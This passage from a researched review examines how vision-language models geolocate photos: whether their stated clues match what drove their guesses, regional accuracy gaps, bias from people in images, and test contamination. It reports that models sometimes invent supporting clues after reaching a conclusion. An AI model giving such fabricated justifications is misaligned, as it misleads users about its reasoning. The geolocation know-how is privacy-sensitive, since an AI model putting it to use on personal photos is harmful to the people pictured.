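The models often stated a conclusion before listing clues to justify it. James Hays, one of the researchers, told Georgia Tech that invented details suspiciously often fit the correct guess. He believes that a model implicitly recognises Italy "for many reasons" and then searches for evidence to support the answer.

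Poor vision could explain some of the errors. Experts often rely on small details that are missing from the models' explanations, such as distant snow poles or the striped ends of a bridge in Panama. To test this, Talreja and colleagues shrank two images from 2880 × 1546 pixels to 256 × 256 and showed both versions to Gemma 3. For one image, Gemma 3 guessed Vermont from the original and the Cotswolds in England from the smaller version. Its first explanation cited a standard US stop sign, and its second cited a "red traffic bollard", which may well have been the same sign. Losing detail can therefore change both the clue and the guess, but two examples with such extreme shrinking aren't enough to tell how much detail a model loses from a normal image.

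### Good answers with poor explanations

A model may base its guess on evidence in the image and still explain the guess poorly. People recognise a friend's face without being able to list the features that distinguish it. A model could likewise recognise Italy from thousands of small regularities in colour, texture and layout. If it can't put these into words, it may give a standard list of Italian features instead.

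GeoRC can't test this possibility because it only compares texts. A better test is to change the image and see whether the answer changes. Li and colleagues hid text in street photos, including shop names and number plates. City accuracy fell by 22–28% for o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and their median errors rose by more than 100 km. In *AI Knows Where You Are*, hiding text in 120 photos of commercial and recreational areas in South Korea made all seven models less accurate, especially at the 100-metre and 1 km thresholds.

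These answers clearly depended on evidence in the image, but much of that evidence was writing. Reading a town's name from a sign takes far less geographic knowledge than recognising the town by its architecture.

A test in which the answer stays the same is harder to interpret. *Doxing via the Lens* (2025) found that o3 could often still locate a photo after the researchers covered one important clue, because it used the others. An unchanged answer therefore doesn't prove that the model had ignored the clue when it was visible.

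Adding a false clue avoids this problem. In an example from *GeoCloak* (2026), a model located a photo in Columbus, Ohio, mainly citing a group of luxury shops. After the researchers added a sign reading "Plaza Marie Jose Marti", the model guessed a distant region and its explanation changed too. In this case, at least, the explanation seems to have reflected something that influenced the answer.

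Models can also give better explanations. *Skill-Conditioned Visual Geolocation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes GeoSkill, which uses a library of written geographic skills. It reached a recall of 63.2 on GeoRC, close to the experts' 65.4. But recall alone is weak evidence of a good explanation, because a model can raise it by listing more clues. Qwen2.5-VL-7B has the highest recall of the models in the table, even though most of the features it lists are irrelevant, according to Talreja and colleagues.

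### GeoChain's 21 questions

Another approach is to ask models about the intermediate steps directly. *GeoChain* (Yerramilli, Pande and colleagues, 2025) pairs every image in a large Mapillary collection with 21 questions and tests eight models on 2,088 of the images. The questions start with visible objects (boats, vehicles, traffic lights and flags), then cover the hemisphere, continent, side of the road people drive on and country, followed by the terrain, climate and size of the town. The last four ask for the language, state or province, city and coordinates. A model's "pass score" is the share of questions it gets right, and coordinates count as right within 50 km.

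Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest pass score, 81.8%, and Gemma 3 the lowest, 59.4%. The table shows results by type of question.

| Model | Visible objects | Terrain and climate | Culture and infrastructure | Hemisphere to city | Coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.1% | 87.4% | 77.9% | 76.8% | 63.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 91.8% | 84.8% | 68.3% | 76.9% | 61.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 92.8% | 84.7% | 67.4% | 69.4% | 51.0% |
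| Gemma 3 27B | 82.3% | 70.7% | 35.0% | 55.2% | 37.6% |

Accuracy dropped sharply at question 10, which asks for the country, and at question 17, which asks whether the place is a small town. It dropped most over the last four questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best on visible objects, but its mean distance error was 1,289 km, compared with 490 km for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Yerramilli and colleagues take this as a sign that models can notice clues without linking them to a place.

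That is a reasonable interpretation, but the object questions are a poor test of whether a model notices useful clues. Most street photos presumably contain no boats, so a model that always answers "no" will usually be right. A bus is also much easier to see than a faint dashed line.

A drop late in the list also doesn't show that a chain of reasoning broke. Thirteen of the questions have yes-or-no answers and three offer a few options, so random guessing would give a pass score of about 35%. The other five are open questions, and four of them come at the end, so scores could drop there because the answers are harder to guess. The models also received all the questions in one prompt, so a model that recognised Melbourne could fill in the hemisphere, the continent and the side of the road from memory, without looking for them in the image.

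The drop at question 17 may have another cause. The researchers set many of the correct answers for whole cities instead of single images. If a photo shows a quiet lane on the edge of a big city, a model that answers "small town" is marked wrong, even though that is a reasonable reading of the photo.

GeoChain also rates how easy each image should be to locate, using a program that measures how much of the image is covered by things GeoGuessr players use as clues, such as houses. All eight models had their largest mean errors on the images rated hardest. This is modest evidence that models rely on some of the same clues as players, although these images may contain less information of any kind.

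In a final experiment, the researchers fine-tuned an older model, Qwen-VL, on 900 examples from five cities and tested it on five others. Its pass score rose from 46.8% to 68.2%, and its mean distance error fell from 5,867 to 2,963 km. They conclude that it learned from the training to connect visual evidence with locations. The training examples didn't include the test cities, so the model can't have memorised them from those examples, but it could have learned which yes-or-no answers are usually right and how to write coordinates. It still placed only 6.3% of the images within 25 km.

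### Location inside the model

One can also look for geographic information without asking the model to explain anything. Locatelli, Tonucci and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models*, did this with "probes". As a model processes an image, each of its layers produces a list of numbers. A probe is a simple linear formula that tries to predict latitude and longitude from those numbers. Its success is

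$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}$$

where $y_i$ is the true value for image $i$, $\hat y_i$ is the prediction and $\bar y$ is the average of the true values. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average location scores 0.

The test images were Flickr photos, sorted into 40 groups by content, and pictures of landmarks. Models trained on both images and text reached an $R^2$ of up to 0.8 for landmarks and streets. Close-ups of objects and food gave much lower values. Models trained only on images mostly averaged below 0.3.

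Different models usually learn from different pictures, so a stricter comparison used models that all trained on the same collection. Only some of them also learned from the captions. The table shows their results on landmarks.

| Type of training | Parameters | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Matching images with captions (MetaCLIP) | 87 million | 0.53 |
| | 300 million | 0.70 |
| | 600 million | 0.73 |
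| Images only (Web-SSL DINO) | 300 million | 0.26 |
| | 1 billion | 0.39 |
| | 7 billion | 0.56 |
| Images only, filling in hidden parts (Web-SSL MAE) | 300 million | 0.11 |
| | 1 billion | 0.14 |

The 300-million-parameter model that learned from captions beat an image-only model more than 20 times its size. This fits the idea that models learn what places look like partly from captions that name them. The models also differed in the amount and method of training, so the captions may not explain the whole gap. The image-only models improved with size, which shows that a model can learn some geography from pictures alone.

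Without a prompt, the information faded in the later layers of Gemma 3. When the prompt asked for latitude and longitude, much more of it remained, and the $R^2$ for Qwen2.5-VL on landmarks reached 0.88. Random words in place of the question had no such effect.

$R^2$ can be high even when the guesses are rough, because placing an image on the right continent already removes most of the error. On landmarks, the probe for Gemma 3 12B had a median error of 963 km, the lowest of five models that the researchers examined more closely. A probe also can't show whether the model uses the information, only that it is present.

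To test whether models use this information, Locatelli and colleagues swapped the numbers most closely tied to location between images. After they inserted numbers from a photo of the Trevi Fountain, Qwen2.5-VL-3B described an Egyptian pyramid as "the Step Pyramid, Rome, Italy". This is direct evidence that these numbers can affect the answer. But across 208 pairs of landmarks and locations, the swap changed the location and kept the landmark's name in at most 11% of cases. In many of the others, the text became garbled or kept the old location.

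These results make Hays's account more plausible, since a model can hold information about a location before it writes any clues. They don't show which visual features the information came from.

### Clues that belong to Street View

Google's cameras and cars also leave "coverage clues" in Street View images that can reveal the country. The player SamPatt, whom Willison quotes, distinguishes three generations of coverage. Generation 2 has low resolution, generation 3 is sharper but has a distinctive blur around the car, and generation 4 is the sharpest. Most countries have only one or two of these. In Nigeria and Tunisia, another car follows Google's. In Senegal, Montenegro and Albania, the software that joins the photos left large rifts in the sky.

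Experts use such clues too. In GeoRC, a language model labeled the points in the experts' chains by type of evidence. It used the label "meta", for clues specific to Street View or the game, 308 times, which is about 8% of all the labels and more than the 218 for language. In one chain, an expert inferred from green plants and flooded fields that Google had photographed part of Bangladesh during the summer monsoon. The expert then narrowed the location down by knowing which divisions Google had driven in that season, which, unlike knowing about the monsoon, is not geographic knowledge.

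The absence of coverage can also be a clue. Georgia joined Street View only in June 2026. Until then, a player could rule it out in most official coverage without knowing what it looks like. Now an unusual camera might identify the country, since Nield (2026) reports in *I spent hours traveling around Google Street View's first photos of Georgia* that Google used special "DustBuster" cameras for its mountains.

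Camera artefacts weaken a claim about geographic knowledge when a model relies on them, because they don't carry over to other photos. A model that links a rift in the sky with Senegal can't use that link to locate a tourist's photo of Dakar. The model's explanation may not reveal that it used an artefact, since the model could recognise the camera and then cite the soil.

Cropping out the car removes only some of these clues, because the camera still affects the image's sharpness and colours. Models also do well on Flickr and unpublished travel photos, which have none of these Street View clues, so the clues can't explain most of their ability. It is still unclear how much the clues raise scores on Street View images. A direct test would compare a model's guesses for Street View images with its guesses for phone photos taken at the same spots, facing the same way.

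## Differences in accuracy between countries and regions

A model can score well on average and still know little about most countries, because test images are spread unevenly among them. On GeoGuessr-50k, a program that always answered "United States" would score about 20%, despite getting every image from the other 123 countries wrong.

### Averages over images and over countries

The usual average gives every image the same weight. A tester can instead work out the accuracy for each country first and then average those figures:

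$$A_{\text{image}} = \frac{\sum_c n_c a_c}{\sum_c n_c}, \qquad A_{\text{country}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_c a_c$$

Here $n_c$ is the number of test images from country $c$, $a_c$ is the model's accuracy on them, and $K$ is the number of countries. Suppose we test two models on 1,000 images from three countries.

| | United States (800 images) | Brazil (150) | Senegal (50) | Average over images | Average over countries |
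|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 60% | 20% | 82.0% | 56.7% |
| Model B | 95% | 54% | 10% | 84.6% | 53.0% |

A model that does slightly better than another in the United States but worse elsewhere can have the higher accuracy averaged over all images, yet the lower accuracy when each country counts equally. On GeoGuessr-50k, a program that always answers "United States" would score 20% averaged over images but only 0.8% averaged over countries.

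Neither average can show a weakness in places the test leaves out. In *TimeSpot*, Wasi, Ridoy and colleagues (2026) tested models on 1,455 photos from 80 countries. Their counts for Asia, Europe, North America and South America add up to that total, so the set seems to have no photos from Africa or Oceania.

Averaging over countries has drawbacks too. Liechtenstein counts as much as India, and in a country with five images, a single lucky guess adds 20 percentage points to that country's accuracy. Another option is to balance the images by area. According to *Pinpoint* (2026), the test set of OpenStreetView-5M has at most one image from each cell of a map grid, so that heavily photographed areas do not dominate. The best choice depends on whether the aim is to measure how well a model will locate holiday photos or how much of the world it recognises.

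### City accuracy in 43 countries

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *VLMs as GeoGuessr Masters*, measured regional differences directly. They asked four models to identify the continent, country, city and street shown in 1,200 Street View images, ten per city. Each model answered three times per image. Half of the images come from the ten largest cities in each of six countries. The other half come from 60 of the world's largest cities, with at most two cities per country.

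The table shows city accuracy on this second half. A city counts as "developed" if it is among the 50 with the most millionaires, as 20 of the 60 are. The last two columns use the United Nations' regional groups. The Western group includes the United States, Canada and Australia as well as Western Europe.

| Model | Developed | Developing | Over 10 million people | Under 10 million | Western group | African group |
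|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.8% | 64.3% | 76.2% | 61.1% | 82.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 62.5% | 61.7% | 68.6% | 57.5% | 71.9% | 62.2% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 39.7% | 33.2% | 45.6% | 28.5% | 44.4% | 24.2% |
| LLaVA-1.6-13B | 20.2% | 7.7% | 19.3% | 6.9% | 27.0% | 7.2% |
| Average | 48.8% | 41.7% | 52.4% | 38.5% | 56.5% | 37.4% |

Huang and colleagues report in their summary that city accuracy was up to 53.8%, with drops of 12.5% for less developed places and 17.0% for sparsely populated ones. The 53.8% is the average of GPT-4o's scores on the two halves (40.4% and 67.2%). The drops are in percentage points, and each is the largest for any one model. LLaVA's accuracy fell by 12.5 points for less developed places, a relative drop of more than 60%, and Llama's fell by 17.0 points for sparsely populated ones. The average drops were 7.1 and 13.9 points, respectively.

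The label "sparsely populated" is also misleading, because it covers cities that have fewer than 10 million people but are still among the largest in the world. The test therefore doesn't measure accuracy in the countryside, where other tests, such as Bharadwaj and colleagues', found it to be lower.

The gap between the Western and African groups was larger, at 19.1 points on average. Huang and colleagues write that all four models followed this pattern, but Gemini did worst in the Asia-Pacific group, and LLaVA did slightly worse in Eastern Europe and Latin America than in Africa. Some of the smaller gaps could be due to chance. A model that can't recognise a city will probably get most of its ten images wrong, so the images are not independent tests. With 20 cities in one group and 40 in the other, GPT-4o's 8.5-point gap between developed and developing cities is weak evidence of a real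 difference.

### Cities that models name too often

The six-country half of the test shows what models answer when they recognise the country but not the city. GPT-4o answered "Lagos" 131 times out of 300 for Nigeria, although only a tenth of the Nigerian images show that city, and it never named Nnewi or Uyo. Gemini answered "São Paulo" in 60.3% of its replies for Brazil, where that city also accounts for only a tenth of the images.

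Huang and colleagues' results don't support another claim in their summary, that the models "consistently predict Sydney" for Australia. Gemini named the right Australian city 54.3% of the time, whereas always answering "Sydney" would score 10%. The paper describes the tendency as weaker in Australia, where the models favoured Brisbane and Melbourne as well as Sydney. LLaVA placed only 3.3% of the Australian images in Australia and often answered with an American city.

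### Changing the people in the picture

People in a photo can also shift a model's guess towards the wrong region. *GeoBiaset* (Niccoli, Dani and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 329 Flickr photos that had nobody in the foreground, 47 from each of seven parts of the world. An image-editing model made 28 versions of each photo by adding a person, varying their race (seven categories), gender (two) and clothing (unspecified or stereotypical for the group). The location stayed the same, so a model that relied only on the scenery should have given much the same answer for every version.

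The table shows the share of guesses within 2,500 km. The first three systems were built for geolocation, and the other four are general models.

| System | Original photo | With a person added | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeoCLIP | 81.9% | 55.3% | 26.6 |
| Img2Loc | 70.3% | 37.5% | 32.8 |
| G3 | 81.6% | 47.8% | 33.8 |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 64.7% | 51.5% | 13.2 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 58.0% | 43.2% | 14.8 |
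| Qwen3-VL-8B | 79.3% | 65.3% | 14.0 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 82.8% | 69.2% | 13.6 |

Niccoli and colleagues describe the drops as 16–47%, but those are relative figures. In points, the drops range from 13 to 34.

Adding a person also hides part of the scene, and the editing can change the background. To separate these effects for GeoCLIP, the researchers covered the added person with a black shape and put the same shape on the original photo. They attribute 8.5 of the 26.6 points to hidden scenery, 0.7 to changes in the background and the remaining 17.4 to the person, about half of that to the face. When they used a blur instead, the gap between the edited and original photos grew from 0.7 to 5.8 points, perhaps because a blurred person is still partly visible, but the person still accounted for most of the drop.

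For each category of person, the researchers listed the countries they associated with it, such as Japan and China for "East Asian". When a model had first placed a photo outside those countries, adding the person moved its guess into them in 16–24% of cases for general models and more than 28% for specialised systems. These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how often a person from another category would have moved the guess to the same countries. GeoCLIP's accuracy fell by a further 15.5 points when a Black person wore stereotypical clothes, but it hardly changed when a Middle Eastern person did.

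A person's appearance can be a reasonable clue to location, since most people in photos of Japan probably do look East Asian. GeoBiaset deliberately breaks this link by pairing every scene with every category of person, so anyone who uses the clue, including a human player, will lose accuracy. The test shows that models use the clue, but not how much weight they should give it. Most suspiciously, accuracy also fell in photos with a recognised landmark, where the person should hardly matter, although the guesses moved less there than in other scenes. Street View tests are probably less affected than tests on travel photos, because Google blurs faces and few people stand close to its cameras.

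### Training images

Huang and colleagues suspect that unbalanced training data causes the regional gaps, but they didn't test this. In 2017, *No Classification without Representation* documented such an imbalance in ImageNet, a widely used training set. Of the images whose origin could be identified, only 1% came from China and 2.1% from India.

In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) examined three large public collections of captioned images. They selected captions that mention one of 20 common things, such as a house, a road or a flag, and used Gemini 2.5 Flash to identify the country from any place names. They also removed images that didn't show the thing mentioned. The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada made up 48.0% of the captions that named a place, while African countries made up 3.8% and South American countries 1.8%. The correlation between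 a country's share and the size of its economy was about 0.82.

More than half of the captions name no place, but these matter less for explaining geolocation because they can't directly teach a model where a picture was taken. A bigger uncertainty is that companies such as OpenAI and Google don't publish their training data, which may be better balanced. The balance depends heavily on language. For example, South America's share was 26.4% in the Spanish captions.

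Country rankings also depend on the counting method. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) searched captions only for country names and ranked China first, the United States third and the United Kingdom eleventh. That is probably because an American caption is more likely to say "Chicago" than "United States", and "china" can also mean crockery. Basu and colleagues' method handles city names, so it is the better guide to where the pictures come from.

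The number of images is only a rough measure of what a model could learn from them. Norway appears more often than Mexico in one of the collections, but its pictures are less varied and mostly show mountains, bridges and views. A model trained on them might recognise a fjord much more easily than an ordinary Norwegian suburb.

Wealth doesn't fully predict accuracy either. In Huang and colleagues' test, GPT-4o named the right country for 97.0% of the Indian images, 97.3% of the American ones, and 86.0% of the Russian ones.

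### Street View coverage and lookalikes

Poor results can also come from the test images rather than from a model's lack of knowledge. Huang and colleagues compared Google's images with ten unpublished photos they took in each of six cities. GPT-4o recognised Shanghai in 93.3% of its answers on their photos but only 36.7% on Google's. Possible reasons are that Google has little coverage of China, which could make its images there unusual, and that the researchers' photos had a wider view. Coverage is also uneven in volunteer collections. Zhang and Wang note that Mapillary has dense coverage in Western Europe and North America but thin coverage in mainland China.

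Memorised Street View images are unlikely to explain the high American scores. In Denver, Las Vegas and New York, city accuracy was 84.6% on images from 2019 and 82.5% on images of the same spots from 2024. Huang and colleagues say the 2024 images were too recent to be in the models' training data.

Some places are hard to locate because they resemble others. *X Marks the Spot* (2026), which describes a system trained for geolocation, gives the example of a forest track in Québec whose conifers also fit southern Scandinavia. One of the system's three attempts placed it on the wrong continent. In *GeoAgent*, Mukherjee, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) found that models mistook Thai locations for Vietnamese ones 23% of the time and made the reverse mistake 18% of the time. The models often correctly described details such as tropical plants and motorcycles, but these clues fit both countries.

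Country accuracy also favours large countries, even if a model locates photos equally well everywhere. A guess that is 300 km off will usually still be in the right country if the photo is from central Brazil, but not if it is from Slovenia. Comparing models with expert players on the same images would show how much of the difficulty is unavoidable. If experts can tell that a picture shows Thailand rather than Vietnam and a model can't, the picture contains clues that the model didn't use.

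### Lack of knowledge or a sensible guess

A model that answers "Lagos" too often may be unable to tell Nigerian cities apart, or it may be playing the odds. The two are easy to confuse. Suppose a street scene fits Kano twice as well as Lagos, but four times as many photos come from Lagos. Then

$$\frac{P(\text{Kano} \mid \text{image})}{P(\text{Lagos} \mid \text{image})} = \frac{P(\text{image} \mid \text{Kano})}{P(\text{image} \mid \text{Lagos})} \times \frac{P(\text{Kano})}{P(\text{Lagos})} = 2 \times \frac{1}{4} = \frac{1}{2}$$

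"Lagos" is the better answer for a random photo from the internet, since it is twice as likely to be right. But in Huang and colleagues' test, both cities have ten images, so the last fraction is 1 and "Kano" would be the better answer. The model has some knowledge of Kano that the score doesn't reflect.

Huang and colleagues' totals show that the models had a limited ability to identify smaller cities and weren't only guessing the largest one. GPT-4o was right in 66 of its 300 answers for Nigeria, and at most 30 of those were Lagos, so at least 36 of the 169 answers in which it didn't say "Lagos" were correct. For Brazil, Gemini was right in at least 33 of the 119 answers in which it didn't say "São Paulo".

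A better test would measure how well a model distinguishes two places regardless of which answer it prefers. Psychologists use a quantity called $d'$ for this:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

Here $H$ is the share of Lagos images that the model labels "Lagos", $F$ is the share of Kano images that it labels "Lagos", and $z$ converts a share into standard deviations of a normal distribution. Suppose one model labels 90% of the Lagos images and 60% of the Kano images "Lagos". Its $d'$ is $1.28 - 0.25 = 1.03$, so it can distinguish the two cities even though it uses the "Lagos" label too often. A second model that labels 90% of both sets "Lagos" also overuses the label, but its $d'$ is 0 because it can't distinguish the cities.

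Zhang and Wang used $d'$ to measure how well five models could distinguish true claims about a photo's location from false ones. The $d'$ was 0.33 when the false location was nearby and 1.20 when it was farthest away. Testers could apply the same method to pairs of countries. They could also tell the model that every country is equally common in the test, which should reduce errors caused by reasonable assumptions about which countries are likely, but wouldn't fix those caused by missing knowledge. Testers could use a probe like the ones Locatelli and colleagues used to check whether the model's internal representations distinguish Kano from Lagos even when its answers don't.

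### Newer models

No published study appears to compare regions for the strongest models of late 2026. The closest is by Mukherjee and colleagues, who tested six models, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash, at 1,200 Street View locations in 46 developed and 54 developing cities. Given four fixed views of each location, all six models had lower mean errors in the developed cities.

| Model | Mean error in developed cities, compared with developing ones (km) |
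|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1,936 ± 885 lower |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1,824 ± 964 lower |
| Llama 4 Scout | 836 ± 763 lower |
| GPT-5 Mini | 683 ± 669 lower |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 452 ± 629 lower |

The sixth model, the specialised Geo-R1 7B, had a gap of 948 km. The two most accurate models had the smallest gaps, and Gemini's could be due to chance. Image quality is unlikely to be the cause, since Mukherjee and colleagues found that the images from developing places were newer and equally sharp. Fame may partly explain the gaps, because all five of the most visited cities, including New York and Tokyo, are in the developed group. The differences in country accuracy are unusable because the paper gives GPT-5 Mini's as +5.7 points in one place and −5.7 in another.

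Other results are mixed. In *AI Knows Where You Are*, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 spread their guesses over more South Korean cities than GPT-4o or the smaller GPT-4.1 models, which is consistent with relying less on "Seoul" as an answer. But in GeoBiaset, larger models were no less sensitive to added people. The drop was 15.7 points for the 38-billion-parameter version of InternVL3.5 and 14.8 for the 8-billion-parameter version.

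Whether a gap has narrowed also depends on how one measures it. If accuracy rose from 60% to 95% in Europe and from 40% to 85% in Africa, the gap would halve from 20 points to 10, but the ratio of Africa's error rate to Europe's would double from 1.5 to 3.

Wongso, Muhammad and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Locating*, offer a measure that is less sensitive to overall accuracy. They calculate how strongly a model's errors cluster on the map, shuffle the right and wrong answers among the locations, and subtract the clustering that remains. A score of about zero means the errors are scattered at random. On everyday photos, the open-weight models they tested were more accurate than an older trained system, but their errors were more clustered. The task was to name what a photo shows, so it is not yet clear whether this holds for geolocation.

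## Leaked images, missing answers and small samples

Some differences between scores have nothing to do with geography. The best-known cause is contamination, which means that a model's training data contains the test images or close relatives that give away their location. There are three kinds:

- The training data may contain the test image itself. This helps only if something attached to the image reveals the place, such as a caption or coordinates.
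- It may contain another picture of the same spot. A model that has seen a captioned photo of a village square may recognise the square from a new angle.
- It may contain pictures of other places by the same photographer. People tend to keep the same camera and return to the same regions, so even a tinted windscreen in a dashcam photo can suggest a region.

### Separating places

Astruc, Dufour and colleagues took precautions against leaked images, missing answers and small samples in *OpenStreetView-5M* (2024). Their dataset has 4.9 million training images and 210,122 test images, and no training image lies within 1 km of a test image. Without this gap, a system could succeed by recognising streets it had already seen.

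Astruc and colleagues also kept each image sequence, a continuous series by one user, entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. Street-level photos often come from a few vehicles that each cover one region, so the vehicle can reveal the location. GeoGuessr players, for example, recognise Ghana by a piece of duct tape on the roof rack of Google's car. Astruc and colleagues acknowledge that pictures taken from the same vehicle on different days can still end up in both sets.

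### Separating photographers

*Where or Who?* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checked five test sets for photographers whose pictures also appear in the "reference data", the images that a specialised system trains on or searches. It counted the account that uploaded a picture as its photographer.

| Test set | Images | Photographers | Images whose photographer is in the reference data |
|---|---|---|---|
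| OpenStreetView-5M | 210,122 | 5,318 | 98.2% |
| YFCC4k | 4,536 | 3,481 | 75.3% |
| YFCC26k | 25,600 | 13,018 | 70.2% |
| MP16-Reason-Test | 12,000 | 9,786 | 56.0% |
| Im2GPS3k | 2,997 | 198 | 0% |

Putting more distance between training and test locations would not have solved the problem, because the overlap was 86.9% even among OpenStreetView-5M test images at least 100 km from every training image. Im2GPS3k has no overlap because its usual training set excludes its photographers. But ten people took a third of its photos, and Astruc and colleagues estimate that 35% of the photos contain too little information to be located.

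To measure the effect, Jiang and colleagues divided OpenStreetView-5M again so that no photographer's images appeared in more than one of the training set, the test set and a small validation set. They kept the 1 km gap and nearly the same mix of countries. The new training set was 18% smaller than the original, which could lower accuracy by itself, so they also made a control set of the same size by removing images at random.

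They then compared three systems on 126,972 test images. PLONK, which generates a location from an image, placed 73.2% of them in the right country with the control set but 46.6% with the photographers separated. Nearest-neighbour retrieval, which copies the location of the most similar image, fell from 69.6% to 42.4%. The QuadTree classifier, which sorts images into map cells, fell from 59.3% to 20.3%. Random removal had changed accuracy by little more than one percentage point.

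Removing a photographer may also remove the only pictures of a region, which could itself lower accuracy. Jiang and colleagues therefore looked separately at map cells that still had training images, and accuracy there fell by 25 to 36 points. Accuracy rose slightly for other test images, whose photographers remained in the new training set, so the new set was not worse in general.

For YFCC4k, a set of Flickr photos, they changed only the database that the systems search. The original database contained 467 of the test photos. The control database left out those photos and enough random others to match the size of the database that excluded all photos by the test photographers. The table shows the share of guesses within 1 km of the true location.

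| System | Original database | Control: no test photos | No photos by the test photographers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeoRanker | 32.7% | 25.1% | 12.1% |
| Nearest-neighbour retrieval | 27.3% | 18.9% | 8.3% |
| G3 | 24.0% | 18.1% | 9.1% |

The first drop, of 6 to 8 points, probably comes almost entirely from removing the identical photos, since the control removed only about 7% of the others. Removing the photographers led to a further drop of 9 to 13 points. Part of this second drop must come from removing other pictures of the same spot, which OpenStreetView-5M already excludes with its 1 km gap.

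### Recognising the photographer

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether the systems favour pictures by the same photographer. On OpenStreetView-5M, the best match found by nearest-neighbour retrieval came from the test image's own photographer 57.9% of the time. The expected rate for a system that ignored the photographer, with matches at the same distances, was 32.3%. For best matches between 200 and 1,000 km away, the figures were 45.1% and 10.1%.

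When the best match was by the same photographer as the test image, the researchers then replaced it with the best match by someone else. Country accuracy on those images fell from 93.1% to 48.3%. For 71% of them, the system had pictures by other photographers taken within 50 km of the right place, but the new best match was that close for only 2.9%.

Pictures by one person also look alike, so the preference might only reflect visual similarity. To check this, Jiang and colleagues used a separate image network, DINOv2, to rate how similar two pictures look. They compared candidates at about the same distance from the right place. When two were equally similar to the test image, the system still tended to rank the one by the test image's photographer higher. A picture by another photographer needed a similarity score 0.08 higher to rank equally well. DINOv2 may miss some resemblances, such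 as a camera's colour cast, but a system that relies on the colour cast is still recognising the camera rather than the place.

### Changes in the rankings

The next table shows how separating the photographers changed the rankings. Jiang and colleagues ranked 11 systems on a sample of 5,000 OpenStreetView-5M images and 10 systems on YFCC4k.

| System | Country accuracy, OpenStreetView-5M | Rank | Within 1 km, YFCC4k | Rank |
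|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLONK | 73.6% → 46.9% | 1 → 4 | – | – |
| GeoRanker | 70.8% → 47.8% | 2 → 3 | 32.7% → 12.1% | 1 → 3 |
| Nearest-neighbour retrieval | 70.7% → 42.4% | 3 → 6 | 27.3% → 8.3% | 2 → 6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66.4% | 4 → 1 | 24.3% | 3 → 1 |
| QuadTree classifier | 60.4% → 20.2% | 5 → 11 | – | – |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 57.9% | 6 → 2 | 17.2% | 5 → 2 |
| G3 | 56.6% → 41.1% | 7 → 7 | 24.0% → 9.1% | 4 → 5 |

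The two general models, Gemini and GPT, moved to the top of the ranking although their scores did not change. PLONK went from 7.2 points ahead of Gemini to 19.5 points behind, a shift far larger than chance could explain. The order of the specialised systems is less certain, since GeoRanker leads PLONK by less than one point.

The same reversal appears on YFCC4k even with the original database. GeoRanker beat Gemini by 6.4 points on photos by photographers in the database but lost by 9.5 points on photos by other photographers. Both figures exclude the 467 identical photos. The standard rankings put GeoRanker ahead, so anyone using them to choose a system for photos by photographers outside the database would have picked the worse one.

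### Checks on general models

The general models' scores stayed the same because Jiang and colleagues couldn't change their training data, so the unchanged scores don't show that these models are free of contamination. As a partial check, the researchers looked for suspiciously exact guesses, since a model that has memorised a photo's coordinates should often land within a few metres. On YFCC4k, only 0.55% of Gemini's guesses and 0.53% of GPT-6.1 Sol's were within 10 metres, compared with 14.4% for G3 with the original database.

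This makes it unlikely that the models often reproduced exact coordinates from their training data, but the check can't detect whether they had memorised a rougher location. A caption usually names a town, so a model that had memorised "Lisbon" might answer with the coordinates of the city centre, several kilometres from the camera.

Jay and colleagues argued, without testing it, that the chance a model had already seen a particular view was "near zero", because Street View consists of billions of images stitched together. This is persuasive for the exact view, especially as they chose the points and camera directions at random, but a model could still have seen the same corner from another angle or in a tourist's photo. The third kind of contamination is also hard to avoid on Street View. Google's own cars take most of the pictures, so a model that has learned the "coverage clues" has in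 effect learned to recognise the photographer. Huang and colleagues' comparison of images from 2019 and 2024 has much the same limits, since both sets show the same spots.

Anthropic repeated its Flickr test with photos from after the models' knowledge cutoff, when their training data ends. It reports a similar distribution of results but gives no figures. The models can't have seen those photos in training, so a similar result suggests that most of their success on the main set did not come from remembering the exact images. Remembering them could still have added a few points. Newer photos can also show places that people have photographed for decades, or come from users whose earlier pictures were in the training data. Testing with unpublished photos also prevents models from having seen the exact images, but those photos can still show familiar places.

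Some rounds in GeoGuesser Bench came from televised finals, and others from places that Mao and colleagues chose themselves. The 23 models ranked almost identically on the two sets, with a rank correlation of 0.97, and 19 of them scored higher on the places chosen by the team. The broadcasts are therefore unlikely to have greatly helped some models and not others.

A stable ranking can't rule out an advantage that all the models share. If every model had gained 300 points from the broadcasts, the order would be the same. The higher scores on the new places are better evidence against a shared advantage, but those places may be easier than the ones in a championship final. Google's images of the new places may also have been in the training data.

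Some of the correlation also comes from models that rarely answer and therefore rank low on both sets. But ranking the models only on the places they answered still gives a correlation of about 0.91.

### Missing answers

A model may reply "unknown", refuse for privacy reasons, run out of steps or give coordinates that the tester's program can't read. The tester must either count these missing answers as misses or leave them out, and the choice can greatly change how the models rank.

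*Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* shows how much this matters. In the table below, the second column gives the average share of replies without usable coordinates across the study's four datasets. The third column covers photos that resemble social media posts, and the last gives an average over all the datasets.

| Model | No usable coordinates | Within 1 km | Country accuracy |
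|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0% | 61.0% | 76.5% |
| GPT-4o | 11.0% | 57.0% | 75.8% |
| o3 | 33.1% | 37.0% | 77.5% |
| o4-mini | 61.4% | 24.0% | 72.0% |
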